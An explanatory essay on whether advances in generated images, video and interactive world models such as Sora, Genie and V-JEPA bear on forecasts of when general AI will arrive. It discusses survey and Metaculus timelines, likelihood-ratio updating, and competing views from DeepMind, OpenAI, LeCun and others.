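# Progress in Generated Images, Video and Interactive Worlds as Evidence about When General AI Will Arrive

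## What is being forecast, and how media generation could bear on it

AI models can now generate photorealistic images of things that never existed, video clips with sound, and scenes that a user can walk through and change. While these tools improved, researchers and forecasters were trying to estimate when an AI system will match people across most or all cognitive tasks. Such a system is called artificial general intelligence (AGI), or general AI.

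Many people connect progress in media generation with the arrival of general AI. In October 2026 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presented Genie 4, a generator of interactive scenes, and wrote that understanding and simulating the world is "a crucial aspect of building AGI", as quoted in The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model*. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* replied that impressive simulations are a long way from human-level intelligence. The disagreement is partly about the technology, but it also depends on two things that such exchanges usually leave vague: which event is being forecast, and how a generator of videos or scenes is supposed to bear on its date.

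### Timelines and their targets

A forecast of when general AI will arrive, or timeline, is best given as a probability for each year. Adding up those probabilities from the present onwards gives a rising curve, and any single quoted date is one point on it. For example, volunteers on the forecasting website Metaculus answer the question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). In August 2025, their combined forecast put a quarter of the probability before 28 November 2027, half before July 2032, three quarters before December 2041, and 1.4% after 2199. A headline that "forecasters expect AGI in 2032" would report only the median. Evidence can also affect some parts of the curve much more than others. News that makes arrival within three years more likely may barely change a forecaster's probabilities for the 2060s.

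Surveys produce the same kind of curve. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. For each milestone, half of the respondents named the years by which it would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached, and the other half gave probabilities for three fixed years. The team fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. The aggregate may therefore match no one's forecast. For example, if one researcher gives a milestone a 10% chance by 2035 and another gives it 50%, the aggregate is 30%.

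Forecasts of general AI vary more in what they predict than the shared label suggests. The term AGI caught on around the turn of the century among researchers who thought their field had become too absorbed in single tasks such as chess, according to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*. They wanted a name for the original goal of broadly capable, humanlike machines. That goal is an aspiration, so it is hard to put a date on. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* points out that even "AI that can match humans at most tasks" leaves room for argument about which tasks count and which humans set the standard.

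Grace and colleagues asked about a stricter standard, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to ignore tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. They also had to consider whether the machines could be built, not whether anyone would adopt them, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption. An AI system that edited films as well as a good human editor but at ten times the cost would not count towards HLMI, though it might count towards general AI on many definitions.

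The same team also asked when "full automation of labor" would arrive, meaning that for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. The aggregate forecast reached 50% in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for full automation, although one would expect nearly the same answer because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differ. They suggest, among other things, that some respondents included physical work when they thought of occupations but not when they thought of tasks. A gap of about seventy years between such similar concepts is a strong reason to compare definitions before comparing forecasts.

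Metaculus takes a different approach and replaces the general description with a short list of tests. The easier list belongs to Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. A single system must:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person by conversation, at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize, a text-only contest;
- score at least 90% on a set of sentences whose pronouns only common sense can resolve;
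- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen, and explore all 24 of its rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

The harder list defines the "first general AI system". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction-market copy of the question, gives the full criteria. In this version, the Turing test lasts two hours, the judges actively try to identify the machine, and participants can send images and audio files as well as text. Given suitable robotic hardware, the system must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions. It must average 90% on a broad question-and-answer test, with no subject below 75%, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.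 It must also be one integrated system, not a bundle of specialised programs, so it must be able, for instance, to report on its progress while it builds the car.

Both lists are much narrower than HLMI. Neither limits cost, and one demonstration is enough for the model car. A system could meet the harder list and still be unable to do most jobs. But the harder list has a demanding robot requirement that the easier one lacks, and in October 2025 the community's dates for the two questions were more than five years apart.

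### How the generators work

The most common method of generating images, called diffusion, trains a neural network to remove noise. The developers mix a captioned image *x* with random noise *ε* to get √*a* · *x* + √(1 − *a*) · *ε*. The picture is almost clean when *a* is close to 1 and almost gone when *a* is close to 0. The network receives this mixture, the caption and the noise level, and estimates *ε*. Training reduces the squared error of that estimate over a vast number of captioned images. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, removes part of what the network estimates to be noise, and repeats this step, often dozens of times, using the user's text each time. Many programs compute the estimate both with and without the text and then exaggerate the difference, which makes the picture match the request more closely. Other generators build an image piece by piece,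 much as a language model builds a sentence. A current product is Images 2.6, released in November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people create 4 billion images a week with the company's tools.

Video diffusion applies the same procedure to a block of frames. The program starts with noise in every frame and removes the noise from all of them together. Because the network's estimate for one frame depends on the others, a red coat tends to stay red throughout the clip. The prompt can include pictures or other clips as well as text. ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026) introduced Seedance 2.5, a video generator that produces up to 30 seconds of video with sound in one pass and accepts as many as 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips as reference material. The user supplies all of this beforehand, and nothing the viewer does while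 the clip plays can change what happens in it.

An interactive generator removes that restriction. It produces a frame, reads the user's latest action, and computes the next frame from the earlier frames, the action and the text description. Researchers call such a system a world model, a term that covers any model that predicts how an environment will change, including in response to actions, whether or not it draws pictures. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds* reports that Genie 4's predecessor ran at 24 frames per second, or about 42 milliseconds per frame, and drew on up to a minute of what had come before. Because of that memory, a tree is still there when the user turns back to it, even though no one programs its position and the system doesn't use a three-dimensional model of the scene.

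Genie 4, the current example, lets users steer with keyboard controls and typed commands, according to NDTV's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4* (2026). *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) announced its release to paying subscribers on 18 November. The Indian Express reports that it keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double its predecessor's limit. DeepMind had claimed "multiple minutes" for Genie 3, so the doubling probably refers to that model's one-minute memory. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) describes the new model's steering as "powered by Gemini models", Google's general-purpose language models, which plan events and check frames while the world model draws them. An impressive Genie 4 scene therefore partly reflects Gemini's abilities.

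### Four links

Media generation could be a cause, a sign, or a consequence of general AI, or part of its definition. Public arguments tend to switch between these relationships, even though they support different conclusions. If every laboratory stopped work on video and interactive generators tomorrow, how, if at all, would the arrival date of general AI change?

If media generators help bring about general AI, halting work on them would delay its arrival. DeepMind claimed such a role for Genie 3, calling it a "key stepping stone on the path to AGI" because AI agents can train in an unlimited supply of simulated environments. The test is whether agents that practise in generated environments then do better elsewhere, and how good the scenes look is poor evidence of that. TechRadar's columnist grants that simulation could help to train robots, but notes that an agent trained on inaccurate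 physics may become very good at problems that do not exist outside the simulation. OpenAI has in effect tried a small version of such a halt. DoNews' *AI视频生成没有「终局」* (2026), a Chinese trade column, reports that the company seems about to revive its video generator Sora half a year after shutting it down. In the meantime OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its flagship general-purpose model. The company's progress over those months evidently did not depend on Sora, but that is little evidence about robots or the longer run.

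If media generators are only a sign of progress toward general AI, then without them it would arrive at the same time, but forecasters would have one less indicator. Video models and language models draw on the same inputs: computing power, data, and knowledge of how to train large networks. A leap in video may therefore be evidence that those inputs are more plentiful or more productive than outsiders had thought. This inference does not require any agent to train in a generated scene, but it is weaker if the leap would also have happened with general AI decades away. A TechRadar columnist raises a fair objection here. He argues that a model can show a ball rolling convincingly down a hill without any grasp of physics, and says he has lost count of the demonstrations people have presented to him as proof that AGI is near.

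Whether general AI requires media generation depends on the definition. HLMI covers every task, including composing hit songs and making films, so machines that fail at these cannot qualify. The weakly general question requires no generated pictures or sound. The harder Metaculus question might, because a judge in its Turing test could presumably ask the machine for a drawing or a voice message. Where media generation is required, a halt in its progress would delay general AI only if no other requirement took longer to meet. If a forecaster gives a 90% chance that the media tasks will be solved by 2030 and an independent 20% chance that everything else will be, the chance of both is 18%. Once the media tasks are solved, that chance rises to 20%, and more progress in video does not raise it further. Some researchers would object that creative work will be among the last tasks machines master.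 When Grace and colleagues asked for an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could take over, 39 answers fell under arts, design, entertainment, sports and media, the fifth most common category.

If rich media are a consequence of general AI, stopping specialised work on media generation would not change when general AI arrives. Today's general-purpose models, which are not general AI on the stricter definitions, already provide a small example of general ability producing media. DoNews describes people using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to make promotional videos from a plain description. The model writes code, gathers material, adds a voice-over and animates the result. The column also reports that GPT-6 Astra can operate professional 3D software such as Blender. On this view, the absence of a perfect film generator is no reason to think general AI is far off. Anyone who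 expects general AI by 2035, and thinks it would quickly make feature films from a prompt possible, should not give such films a median date of 2045.

### How far an observation should move a forecast

Whichever link a forecaster has in mind, the size of the update depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to general AI by 2030, then sees a striking new video model that she judges to be 1.5 times as probable if general AI is that near as if it is further away. Her initial odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 1.5 gives odds of 0.375, which is a probability of 0.375/1.375, or about 27%. If she had judged the model equally probable either way, the ratio would have been 1 and her forecast would have stayed at 20%, no matter how striking the model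 was.

A superb video generator cannot help anyone tell a world where general AI arrives by 2030 from one where it arrives in 2060 if it is almost certain in both. People miss this when they ask only how likely the generator would be in the first world. When there are many impressive releases, the later ones deserve ratios much closer to 1, because the releases share causes and anyone who has seen the first few already expects the next. A forecaster who instead applied the ratio of 1.5 afresh to each of ten releases would mistakenly climb from 20% to about 94%.

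How a clip was made also matters to the forecast. A specialised video generator could produce the same flawless thirty-second clip as a general-purpose model that wrote the script, ran the 3D software and corrected its own mistakes. The general-purpose model's clip should move a forecast of general AI further, because making it required planning and tool use, which most jobs also require.

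## The view that generating realistic worlds is a step towards general AI

Many people who build video and world generators believe their work will help bring about general AI, and they give two reasons. OpenAI's Sora team argued that a network cannot learn to predict video well without learning how the world works. Google DeepMind's Genie team argues that AI agents need vast amounts of practice and that generated worlds can provide it. Either argument could be right even if the other is wrong. Agents might learn a lot in Genie's worlds even if those worlds get some of the physics wrong, and a video model might come to understand the world even if no agent ever trains in its output.

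### Understanding as a by-product of prediction

In February 2024 OpenAI showed the first version of Sora, which made video clips of up to a minute. OpenAI's technical report, *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), called the scaling of video models "a promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world". According to the Chinese newspaper 海峡都市报 (2024), OpenAI's website described the ability to understand and simulate the real world as an important milestone for achieving general AI. Runway, another maker of video generators, had predicted in December 2023 that the next major advance in AI would come from systems that understand the visual world and its dynamics.

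The argument from video to general AI runs roughly like this:

1. To predict video well, a network needs an internal model of objects, causes and people.
2. Its predictions improve as developers add computing power and data.
3. With enough of both, therefore, the internal model will amount to a general understanding of the world.

Bill Peebles, the head of the Sora team, defended the first step in a 2025 interview, Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*. He said that language models work with very simple units of text, but that to predict the next unit "you need to develop an internal representation of how the world functions". He expects the same of video, only more plainly, because video records what the world looks like. He said a world simulator would also help to predict how a cartoon will unfold and how the conversation he was then having might unfold, which depends on what the speakers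 know and want. The argument is quite strong when taken to the limit, because a network that could correctly continue any video could continue one of a mathematician halfway through a proof at a whiteboard, which would require it to produce the rest of the proof.

Sora's design lets it carry information about objects through a clip. One network compresses the video, and the program cuts the result into small blocks, each covering a patch of the picture for a short stretch of time. As the main network removes the noise, a mechanism called attention lets each block draw on every other. If a dog walks behind a post, the blocks where it should reappear can draw on the blocks where it disappeared. Peebles attributes the model's object permanence, meaning that things continue to exist while out of sight, to this access to the whole clip.

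OpenAI reported that Sora often, though not always, kept people and objects consistent in this way. Scenes held their three-dimensional shape as the camera moved, a painter's strokes could stay on the canvas, and a man could leave bite marks in a burger. When the prompt mentioned Minecraft, Sora drew the game's world and controlled the player in it. The developers had built in nothing specific to objects or three dimensions, and they called these abilities "purely phenomena of scale". Jim Fan, a senior scientist at Nvidia, described Sora as a data-driven physics engine. Peebles said that when a player misses a free throw in Sora 2, the 2025 successor, the ball will usually rebound off the backboard, whereas a weaker model might guide it into the hoop because the user asked for a basket.

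These examples are evidence that video models learn something about how scenes behave. But OpenAI chose them, and it admitted that Sora got shattering glass wrong and that food in its videos did not always change when someone ate it. Controlled tests of physics, such as those in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, are better evidence than examples a developer selects. OpenAI also used GPT to turn users' short prompts into long, detailed ones, so some of what looks like Sora's understanding of a request is GPT's.

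A larger difficulty is that a model can predict video well and still get the mathematics wrong. Suppose the mathematician's next digit covers 600 of the 921,600 pixels in a 1,280 by 720 frame, or less than 0.1%. A model that gets the light, the hand and the marker right but the digit wrong has predicted the frame almost perfectly. In text, the same digit might be a whole token, so the error would count in full. Training on video therefore rewards a model for predicting textures and motion long before it rewards it for getting the mathematics right.

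Peebles concedes that "the intelligence per bit of video" is much lower than that of text, but says there is so much more video that the total is higher. That may be true, but extracting that intelligence takes compute, and he also calls video the most compute-intensive kind of data to work with.

For the second step, OpenAI showed clips that Sora had generated from the same prompts and starting noise at different points in training. The clips improved markedly as the computing power used in training grew. Scale does not fully explain the progress made by Sora 2, however. When an interviewer asked whether the new model was purely a product of scaling, Peebles answered that the team had spent a long time on basic research into generative modelling. He still attributed the more intelligent behaviour of the characters in its videos mostly to scale. Dependence on research makes the timing of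 progress harder to forecast, because a company can schedule a larger training run but can't predict when its researchers will have a new idea.

Even an excellent simulator would not obviously be a general AI, because predicting what will happen is different from deciding what to do. But simulating someone who makes decisions might get around this. Peebles, for example, imagines digital copies of users that live inside Sora, do knowledge work there and report back. If a simulated accountant did the accounts correctly, it would hardly matter that the underlying program was only predicting video.

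But he also assumes that there are limits to how much computation can run inside such a simulation, and he thinks video is a weak source of information on subjects such as quantum mechanics, which nobody can film. When he said that video alone may be "kind of AGI complete for building a general purpose world simulator", he meant only that it might be enough to build the simulator. He called it an open question which other kinds of data a general system should have.

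The Sora team also compared its progress with that of language models. In early 2024 Peebles and his colleague Tim Brooks called Sora "the GPT-1 of video", after OpenAI's first GPT model of 2018, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora is the "GPT-1 of video"* reports. They expected larger video models to master causality and complex physical processes, much as larger language models had become coherent. In 2025 Peebles said that Sora 2 was equivalent to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and that video still needed a breakthrough like GPT-4 before it could be useful for science.

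If the comparison holds, video was advancing fast, because Sora took less than two years to make the progress that took language models about four. But Peebles was mainly talking about usability and mass adoption. Nobody has shown how steps on that scale relate to progress towards general AI, and GPT-4 itself was not general AI. *The lessons from Sora's death*, a Financial Times Chinese column on Sora's closure, argued that AI storytelling depends more on "the causal logic between plot points" than on adding pixels. The Sora team had expected scaling up to bring causality, among other things.

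### Practice in generated worlds

DeepMind's argument is about agents, AI systems that pursue goals by acting. It has four steps:

1. An agent becomes general by practising in a great many different situations.
2. The real world supplies such situations slowly, and mistakes there can be expensive or dangerous.
3. A world model can generate them without limit.
4. What an agent learns in generated worlds carries over to other places.

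Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, gave the third step, an "unlimited curriculum" of simulated environments, as the reason for calling world models a stepping stone to general AI. According to a TechCrunch report quoted in Human Progress' *DeepMind thinks its new model presents a stepping stone toward AGI*, Fruchter welcomed the system's uses in games and education but thought its main value lay in training agents for general-purpose tasks, which he called essential to reaching general AI.

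The computer scientist Jeff Clune had made a more ambitious version of the argument in 2019. In a paper on what he called AI-generating algorithms, he proposed to reach general AI by automating the search for it. His plan was to automate the design of the network, the design of its learning algorithm, and the generation of training environments. Even an endless supply of worlds would therefore leave much of the plan to be done.

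The best precedent is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which became superhuman at Go and chess by playing against itself. A simulator of Go is exact and each game takes little computation, so the program could play far more games than any person. DeepMind's co-founder, Demis Hassabis, cited AlphaZero while discussing systems that keep learning (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*). He added that games are much easier than "the messy real world" and that it remains to be seen whether such techniques will carry over.

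World models could extend the method to places whose rules nobody can write down. A thousand agents practising in parallel, each in a world that runs in real time, would collect about two years and nine months of experience every day. In practice, the total would be limited by how much a laboratory is willing to spend on computing. Developers could also expose agents to rare or dangerous situations, because Genie 3 lets a user type in an event, such as a change in the weather, while the scene is running.

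DeepMind's 2025 demonstration was more modest. The team used Genie 3 to generate worlds for SIMA, its agent for 3D virtual settings, then gave the agent a goal in each world and let it send navigation commands. Genie 3 received the commands but not the goal, so it could not simply generate the desired outcome. The test showed that an agent can pursue goals in a generated world. But the agent was not trained there, so the test does not show whether such practice would make it better at anything else, which is the fourth and most important step in the argument.

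The limitations that Parker-Holder and Fruchter list also narrow the third step. Genie 3 could produce any number of places, but an agent could take only a small range of actions in them. For example, an agent might be able to walk through many different kitchens but not cook in any of them. Sessions also lasted only a few minutes, and interaction among several independent agents remained an open research problem.

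How much simulated worlds matter for general AI depends heavily on what general AI has to do. Language models learned to write and program largely from text, without moving through a physical or simulated space. If general AI must also handle the physical world, practice in simulated places looks much more important.

### Hassabis on the missing breakthroughs

Hassabis includes physical ability in his definition of general AI. At Davos in January 2026, he told Kantrowitz that general AI means "a system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities humans can". His examples included the bodily skill of elite athletes, coming up with a theory like general relativity, and inventing a new genre of art. He said existing systems were "nowhere near" such creativity, and he put general AI five to ten years away.

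He also thinks that general AI needs a world model. DonanımHaber's *ChatGPT gibi büyük dil modelleriyle AGI'a ulaşılabilir mi*, a Turkish news report from the same month, summarises his view that language models are very good at patterns but do not understand why A leads to B, and that real scientific discovery requires an internal simulation with which to run thought experiments. It also attributes to him the claim that hybrid systems do 20 to 30% better than pure language models on complex reasoning tasks, but it does not specify the tasks, so the figure is worth little. Image generators impress him too. Kantrowitz reminded him that he had named Nano Banana, Google's image generator, when asked on DeepMind's own podcast whether any current system was close to general AI.

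Yet when Hassabis listed what was still missing, he mentioned continual learning, better memory, more efficient use of context (the material a model can consider at once), and better long-term reasoning and planning. He said scaling up existing ideas might supply these, but he thought they would more likely require one or two big innovations. A few months later, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*, he gave a similar list on a podcast and added greater consistency. Neither list includes better pictures. Progress on memory would help Genie as well as chatbots, but a system could generate a flawless street scene and still be incapable of continual learning.

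Hassabis's estimates of when general AI would arrive changed considerably during 2026. In January he said five to ten years, which meant 2031 to 2036. DonanımHaber, however, reported that he put the chance of general AI by 2030 at about 50%, which is hard to reconcile with a range that begins in 2031. On the podcast he saw a "very good chance" of it within five years. By about the start of June he was saying "2030 plus or minus a year", as Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent sceptic, pointed out in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026). Marcus compared this with the January statement and sided with the longer January estimate.

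In October, *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) reported from a Wall Street Journal interview that Hassabis now expected general AI within two to three years. His standard for general AI apparently remained high. In February he had proposed testing whether a system given only the science known before 1901 could work out Einstein's 1905 papers.

Hassabis, a well-informed insider, has shortened his forecast considerably while working on world models. That is some evidence that general AI is nearer, but the change is hard to attribute to Genie. Hassabis also sees DeepMind's language models and the rest of its research, and he gives only one overall date, so we can't tell which of them changed his forecast.

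### From "on the path" to "soon"

Others used Sora to predict when general AI would arrive. Within days of the first demonstration, Zhou Hongyi, the founder and chairman of the Chinese security company 360, wrote on the social network Weibo that it meant general AI would take one year instead of ten, as 海峡都市报 reported on 20 February 2024. In another Chinese account of his remarks, the new figure was one to two years.

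Zhou explained his reasoning in Global Times' *Chinese firms can narrow AI gap with US* (2024). A drawing program can depict a dog in the snow by imitating pictures, he said, but showing the dog frolicking as the snow falls requires common sense about the real world. He thought GPT had cleared the first major hurdle by letting people and machines understand each other. But a robot that fetches tomatoes and fries eggs must also know that a dropped egg breaks and a dropped tomato does not, and he thought OpenAI might have unintentionally achieved this kind of understanding with Sora. In that interview he said Sora brought general AI "a step closer" but gave no date.

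Generating realistic worlds is plausibly a step towards general AI, but the predicted date isn't plausible. Sora could have cut the wait from ten years to one only if learning the rules of the physical world was nine-tenths of the remaining work and Sora had nearly finished it. OpenAI's own account of Sora's errors with glass and food was reason enough to doubt that it had. In January 2026, a month before the later, two-year deadline, Hassabis still thought that one or two breakthroughs were missing.

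The Chinese commentator 刘 made the same inference more cautiously in *OpenAI全新发布的Sora,到底意味着什么*. He quoted OpenAI's sentence about a promising path to simulators, which contained no claim about the speed of progress. He then wondered what would happen if such a system could learn from all the world's public cameras, and concluded that general AI might be arriving faster.

Stephen Balaban, a co-founder of the computing company Lambda, considered Sora's general capabilities and its improvement with more computing power the strongest evidence yet that simple scaling will lead to general AI. He estimated that general AI was one to two orders of magnitude away, presumably meaning that it would take ten to a hundred times more computing power. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that he did not share this view and that Sora "did not update me much". He thought Sora was technically impressive but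 not unexpected.

Balaban's version can at least be used to estimate a date. If the computing power behind leading models grew fourfold a year, it would take about 20 months to increase tenfold and about 40 to increase a hundredfold. Counting from February 2024, general AI would arrive between late 2025 and the middle of 2027. But Sora's clips showed only that video gets better with more computing power, not that a tenfold or hundredfold increase would lead to general AI. Nobody knew how good a video model would have to be to count as general AI, or whether any video model would.

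Mowshowitz reacted as if the likelihood ratio were close to 1. Text and image models had already improved with scale, so a good video model was not very surprising. A forecaster who had seriously doubted that networks could learn any physics from video had more reason to change her mind.

Even if general AI requires a world simulator, predicting when general AI will arrive also requires estimating how long the other steps will take. Suppose the only other requirement is continual learning, a way for systems to keep learning after their training ends. If researchers can start on continual learning only once they have a good simulator, getting the simulator five years earlier brings general AI forward by five years, but the date still depends on how long continual learning then takes. If researchers can work on both at once, and continual learning is due in 2040, general AI arrives in 2040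 whether the simulator comes in 2028 or 2033.

DeepMind's phrase "stepping stone" suggests that general AI must wait for world models, which is partly true for agents that train in generated worlds. But Hassabis told Kantrowitz that his laboratory was scaling current methods and searching for new ones at the same time, "with maximum force". To the extent that the work runs in parallel, a better Genie brings general AI sooner only if the world model would otherwise have been the last part completed. In January, the part Hassabis described as not yet "cracked" was continual learning.

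## The view that media generation says little about when general AI will arrive

Some people who think general AI is close, and some who think it needs major new ideas, agree that better generated videos are weak evidence about when it will arrive. Yann LeCun, a winner of the 2018 Turing Award and for many years a chief scientist at Meta, thinks that generating pixels is the wrong way to learn about the world. He doesn't expect language models to reach general AI on their own either. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, does expect work on language models to lead to general AI, and regards video generation as a separate line of work that his company can do without for now.

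### LeCun's case against predicting pixels

LeCun agrees with the builders of Sora and Genie about a good deal. He thinks an agent needs a world model, because it cannot plan unless it can foresee what its actions will do, and that it should learn this model largely by watching. He disagrees about what the model should predict. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Most of the detail in a future scene is unpredictable. When a glass falls off a table, nobody can say where each splinter will land.
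2. Most of that detail is irrelevant to action. To decide whether to catch the glass, an agent needs to know only that it will probably break.
3. A model that learns by reproducing pixels must deal with the detail anyway, which uses up capacity and computing power.
4. A model should therefore predict a compressed, or latent, description of the scene that leaves such detail out.

A model that minimizes squared error blurs details it cannot predict. Suppose a leaf is equally likely to drift left or right, and a certain pixel will have brightness 1 if it drifts left and 0 if it drifts right. A model that guesses *g* has an expected squared error of ½(1 − *g*)² + ½*g*², which is smallest when *g* is 0.5. The best single guess is therefore a leaf at half brightness on both sides, even though the real leaf can only drift to one.

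Diffusion models largely avoid this problem because each run produces one possible future, with a whole leaf on one side or the other. But the model also has to draw the leaf's veins and shadow, which an agent crossing the garden doesn't need. LeCun's complaint about wasted effort therefore still applies, though how much the waste matters is an empirical question, since a wasteful method can still beat a more efficient one if computing power is cheap enough.

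### Prediction without pictures

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) proposed an alternative called the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder *E*, turns the visible part of a scene, *x*, into a list of numbers. A second encoder, *E′*, does the same for the missing part, *y*, which might be a hidden region or a later moment. A predictor, *P*, predicts the second list from the first and a variable *z*, which stands for whatever *x* leaves open, such as which way a leaf will drift. Training reduces the distance between *P*(*E*(*x*), *z*) and *E′*(*y*), so the system never has to generate an image of the missing part.

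Because the encoders are learned too, they can drop details that the predictor could never guess. But they could also learn to give the same numbers for every scene, which would make the prediction error zero even though the model had learned nothing. To prevent this failure, called collapse, LeCun proposed rewarding descriptions that keep as much information as possible about the scene while remaining predictable, and limiting how much information *z* can carry.

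Meta built the fullest public demonstration of LeCun's approach, V-JEPA 2, in June 2025, while he still worked there. It learned from over a million hours of internet video by predicting descriptions of masked regions. According to *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, it reached 77.3% accuracy on a test of recognising motions. On a test of anticipating what a person in a kitchen will do next, it scored 39.7 on a measure of how often the right action is among five guesses.

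The paper *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes training the system further on only 62 hours of unlabelled robot video, which taught it how a robot's movements change the scene. To plan, the system uses its predictor to test possible movements and chooses those whose predicted result is closest to the description of the goal. Robot arms could then grasp and move objects in places new to the system, without training for the particular task.

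This is good evidence that a machine can learn useful things from video and act on them without generating any, but much weaker evidence that latent prediction leads to general AI. The robot planned towards subgoals it had been given, and breaking a large task into subgoals is a big part of planning. The paper also acknowledges that the robot's abilities depend on what the learned description captures. If the encoder drops the crack in a mug as irrelevant detail, the robot can't take the crack into account when it plans.

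蒋 (2026) reports similar reservations in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, a Chinese feature from August on world models. Randall Balestriero, who has built JEPA models with LeCun, says the biggest unknown is how to tell whether the information a model extracts is useful. 蒋 concludes that it remains unclear whether V-JEPA 2's descriptions are rich enough for an agent that must reason and plan in an open environment.

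It also distinguishes controlling something from producing pictures of it. It describes Genie 3 as essentially a video game simulator, and Marble, a product of Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs, as a generator of 3D video. A true world model, on this view, would sit inside an agent and let it predict the results of its decisions before it acts. It quotes LeCun as saying that he cannot imagine an agentic system without this ability. By this standard, whether a scene would fool a viewer is the wrong test, because a blurry or invisible prediction could still guide a robot well.

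LeCun left Meta in December 2025 and founded a company, AMI, to build such models. It raised over $1 billion in 2026. Its investors are betting partly on the method's modest need for training data, which might bring it into practical use sooner. But even LeCun regards a world model as only one essential component of an intelligent system.

### Pixel and latent prediction may converge

The two methods are less distinct than the argument suggests. Danijar Hafner led the work on Dreamer 4, a DeepMind agent that learned Minecraft from recordings of people playing. He said in the same feature that Dreamer 4 learns about the world at the level of pixels but makes its predictions in an abstract space. He finds JEPA promising but doubts that a model should compress reality so severely.

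Sora's main network also works on compressed video, but the compression has to keep enough detail to rebuild the picture, whereas a JEPA encoder can permanently discard details such as the veins of a leaf.

If the methods do converge, LeCun could be right about the best training objective and still be wrong to dismiss video generators as evidence. Both approaches need vast amounts of video and networks that can learn from it, so an advance in one may help the other. A forecaster would then want to know whether a new generator's internal predictions had improved along with its pictures. Better tracking of hidden objects might be some evidence of progress toward general AI, but sharper textures would not.

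### Doubts that also apply to latent models

When Sora first appeared, Gary Marcus objected that it modelled how images change over time, not what the things in them do. He thinks glitches such as animals appearing from nowhere come from the way the system works, so more data will not fix them. He has long argued that general AI needs explicit, structured knowledge of objects and their relations. A learned description that nobody can inspect might not satisfy him, even if it contained no pixels.

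Melanie Mitchell has doubts about the concept of a "world model". She said in the feature that the term has come to stand for everything existing AI systems lack, while researchers still don't know what such a model should represent or whether representing physical reality would produce general intelligence. She thinks compressed models of the world are important and could bring real improvements, but she stresses that current systems also lack metacognition, meaning knowledge of what they know and how uncertain their predictions are. A video generator gives the viewer no warning when it shows a plausible but wrong outcome, and a latent model could also assign high confidence to a wrong prediction.

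The cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum adds that people's mental models include causes, hypothetical situations and other people's minds, and he doubts that scaling up today's world models will reproduce all of this. If he and Mitchell are right, important work would remain even if LeCun's method succeeded completely. However, their lists of missing abilities do not include estimates of when AI will gain them, which could take three years or thirty.

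### The route through language and code

Brockman considers it settled that language models will lead to AGI. In Kantrowitz's interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he said of text models that "it is going to go to AGI" and that OpenAI had "line of sight" to much better ones within the year. His evidence included a problem that a physicist had worked on for some time and that OpenAI's model solved in 12 hours. The Decoder's *GPT reasoning models have "line of sight" to AGI* notes that LeCun and Demis Hassabis both dispute that language models alone will be enough to reach AGI. One solved physics problem cannot settle that dispute, because the two men doubt the breadth of these systems more than their best results.

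The strongest reason to expect general AI to come through language and code is that AI research consists largely of reading, programming and running experiments on computers. A model that did this well could help design its successors, and might also find what present systems lack, including better ways to learn from video. On this view, a laboratory can leave video until later, even if general AI will eventually need to understand it, because automated researchers will do the work faster than people would.

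Brockman described the Sora models as "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT series. His distinction is based on how a model works, so it separates some media generators from others. OpenAI kept its image generator, which he said uses the GPT architecture, and kept developing speech. Progress in ChatGPT's images may therefore be weak evidence about the models he expects to become general AI, though stronger evidence than a better Sora would have been.

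Anthropic made a similar choice earlier. It built its business on the Claude chatbot and the programming tool Claude Code, and it has not released an image or video generator. Its models are still among the strongest available, so a company can reach the front of the field without selling generated media. But the choice doesn't show how Anthropic's researchers rate video as a route to general AI, because a company with limited computing power and many programmers among its paying customers would have good reason to stay out of video whatever its researchers thought.

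### Why OpenAI closed Sora

On 24 March 2026, less than six months after releasing Sora 2, OpenAI announced that it would wind down Sora as a product. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* confirms that the app and website closed on 26 April, and gives 24 September as the closing date for the API, which let other companies' software use the model.

OpenAI's leaders attributed the decision to a shortage of computing power. Brockman said the company would not have enough even for its two top priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said OpenAI had to concentrate its computing on the "next generation of automated researchers and companies", according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating*. He compared the decision with an earlier one to close several projects that were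 going well, including robotics, when GPT-3 began to look more important.

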